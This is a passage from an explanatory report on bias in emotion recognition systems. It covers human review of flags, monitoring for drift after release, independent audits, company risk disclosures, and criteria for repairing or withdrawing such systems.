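Operators often propose having a person check each flag. Ben Green reviewed such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. In emotion recognition, the reviewer may also share the system's bias, such as a tendency to read Black faces as angry.

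Suppose a system raises 594 false alarms in one group and 990 in another, as in the earlier example of 10,000 travellers from each. If reviewers overturn 80% of the false alarms in the first group and 60% in the second, 119 calm people in the first group and 396 in the second still get stopped. Review reduces the number of false alarms in both groups, but it increases the ratio between the second group and the first from 1.7 to 3.3.

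Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the system's label. The operator should mix some unflagged cases into their queue to find missed cases and to check whether reviewers simply confirm every case they receive.

Review works better when the person concerned can give their side. Mohammad includes disclosure of automation, contestability and recourse among his ethical considerations. The operator should tell people before the system analyses them and offer a way to avoid it. Anyone the system flags should be able to see the label, the recording and the decision that followed, and have someone who did not make the decision reconsider it. Their own account of what they felt should count as evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should delete every copy of the label. People who never learn of the label cannot appeal, so operators can learn little about a covert system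 from complaint numbers.

### Monitoring after release

A repaired system can drift when the people in front of the camera change, staff move a threshold, or the supplier replaces the underlying model. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that providers can change an AI system without telling the organisations that use it. There seems to be no published evidence on how often to check an emotion recognition system, so the intervals in the table are only a reasonable starting point.

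| What to log for each group | What a change can reveal | How often to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people given each label | A new prior, a moved threshold or a different population | Weekly at a busy site, monthly elsewhere |
| Share of people given no answer | Inputs the system handles badly, such as a new camera angle | The same |
| Share of flags that reviewers overturn | More false alarms, or a change in the reviewers | Monthly |
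| Appeals and their outcomes | Harm that the other figures miss | Monthly |
| Recall and false positive rate on a fresh labelled sample | Whether the gap has returned | Every six months and after any change to the system |

The number of people screened limits how quickly a site can detect a problem. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in a group's flag rate from 6% to 8%, a site needs about 2,500 people from that group in each of the two periods it compares. A site that screens 500 of them a week would have to wait five weeks.

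Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the system has not changed, a weekly test at the usual 5% level would still signal a problem two or three times a year. Requiring a signal in two successive weeks would cut this to about one false alarm every eight years, if the weeks are independent. A change of model version, prompt, threshold, data supplier, site or language should trigger a new audit even before the monitored figures change. So should a growing gap between one group's rate of overturned flags and the rates for other groups.

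The operator needs group labels for all these steps. It can collect them for a random sample of people, under the legal conditions for sensitive data, instead of classifying everyone who passes the camera by group.

### Outside checks

There is some evidence that public audits lead AI providers to reduce bias. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which providers narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit published them. Auditors have to repeat the work for each new version.

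Published results make audits easier to compare. Hosseini and colleagues recommend that developers report bias scores alongside accuracy, and the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) treats standardised reporting as a prerequisite for further technical progress. A single composite score is a poor format because rankings based on such scores change easily. Buyers would learn more from recall and false positive rates for each group, reported with the number of people tested.

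In 2024 the IEEE, an engineering association, published standard 7014 on emulated empathy, which sets out ethical considerations and practices for systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states. The standard is voluntary and concerns how organisations design and use these systems, so a vendor's conformity is useful evidence of care but does not show that error rates are equal across groups.

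Mohammad's ethics sheet is less formal and more specific. Its fifty considerations cover task design, data, method, evaluation, and the effects on privacy and social groups. An auditor can turn many of them into questions for a vendor, such as who benefits from the automation and whom the data leave out. Mohammad presents the sheet as one perspective among many, and one of the fifty items is a warning about ethics washing, which is a risk here because a vendor can easily cite a checklist without changing anything.

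Companies' own disclosures are a weak substitute for outside checks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases, recorded mostly from news reports, to the risk statements that listed companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 950 cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not previously disclosed such a risk, and in one of these it added the risk afterwards.

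Among incidents that demean or stereotype groups, the share with no matching disclosure in company filings fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. But a match can be one general sentence about AI, and the filings are meant to inform investors of financial risks. Most of the 9,001 incidents in the databases involved no company that files with the regulator, so a privately held emotion recognition vendor would not appear in the filings.

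### Repair or withdrawal

The case for repair is that many gaps between groups are ordinary engineering faults with known remedies. Labelled data from a few dozen children corrected most of the errors that Hallmen and colleagues found, with almost no loss of performance on adults. Better labels and balanced data also narrow gaps, and skewed data make models less accurate, so making a model fairer often improves its performance. Withdrawing a system can also harm people. If a hospital switches off a pain detector because it misses more pain in one group of infants, the staff who take over may miss more pain in every group, and they have prejudices of their own that nobody records.

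People who favour withdrawal can accept all of these results and still want the systems withdrawn. Every repair makes the system agree with its labels equally well across groups, but the labels mostly record what observers think they see. Mohammad says machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, although he thinks limited inferences can be useful in some contexts. Repairs also fail to carry over from one site to another, so an operator with 50 sites may need many of them, and the people on camera are subject to the errors until each repair works. Equal error rates also don't prevent a minority from being the only group monitored, if its district is the only one with cameras.

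The case for withdrawing a system is stronger when its output affects someone who cannot refuse, such as a detainee, traveller or job applicant. Repair makes more sense when the system helps the person it observes, its claims can be checked, and someone can correct a mistake before it does harm. Hallmen and colleagues, who offer one of the most effective repairs, similarly write that affect predictions should not drive diagnostic, disciplinary or access decisions.

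An operator should end a deployment, and not merely pause it, if any of these findings holds:

- The use is unlawful, or it would harm the people watched even if every label were correct.
- Decisions about individuals depend on what they feel, and the vendor has no evidence from the setting that the system detects it.
- The system does little better than guessing for a group it will be used on. Hallmen and colleagues found this for children filmed reacting naturally, where five models labelled 30% to 42% of clips correctly and always answering "happy" would have scored 34%.
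- A false positive gap that harms people remains after repair, on new test cases from the site.
- There is direct evidence that someone injected a group prior, and the operator cannot replace or rebuild the parts that person could have changed.
- The operator will not log results by group, or will not let people learn of a label and contest it.
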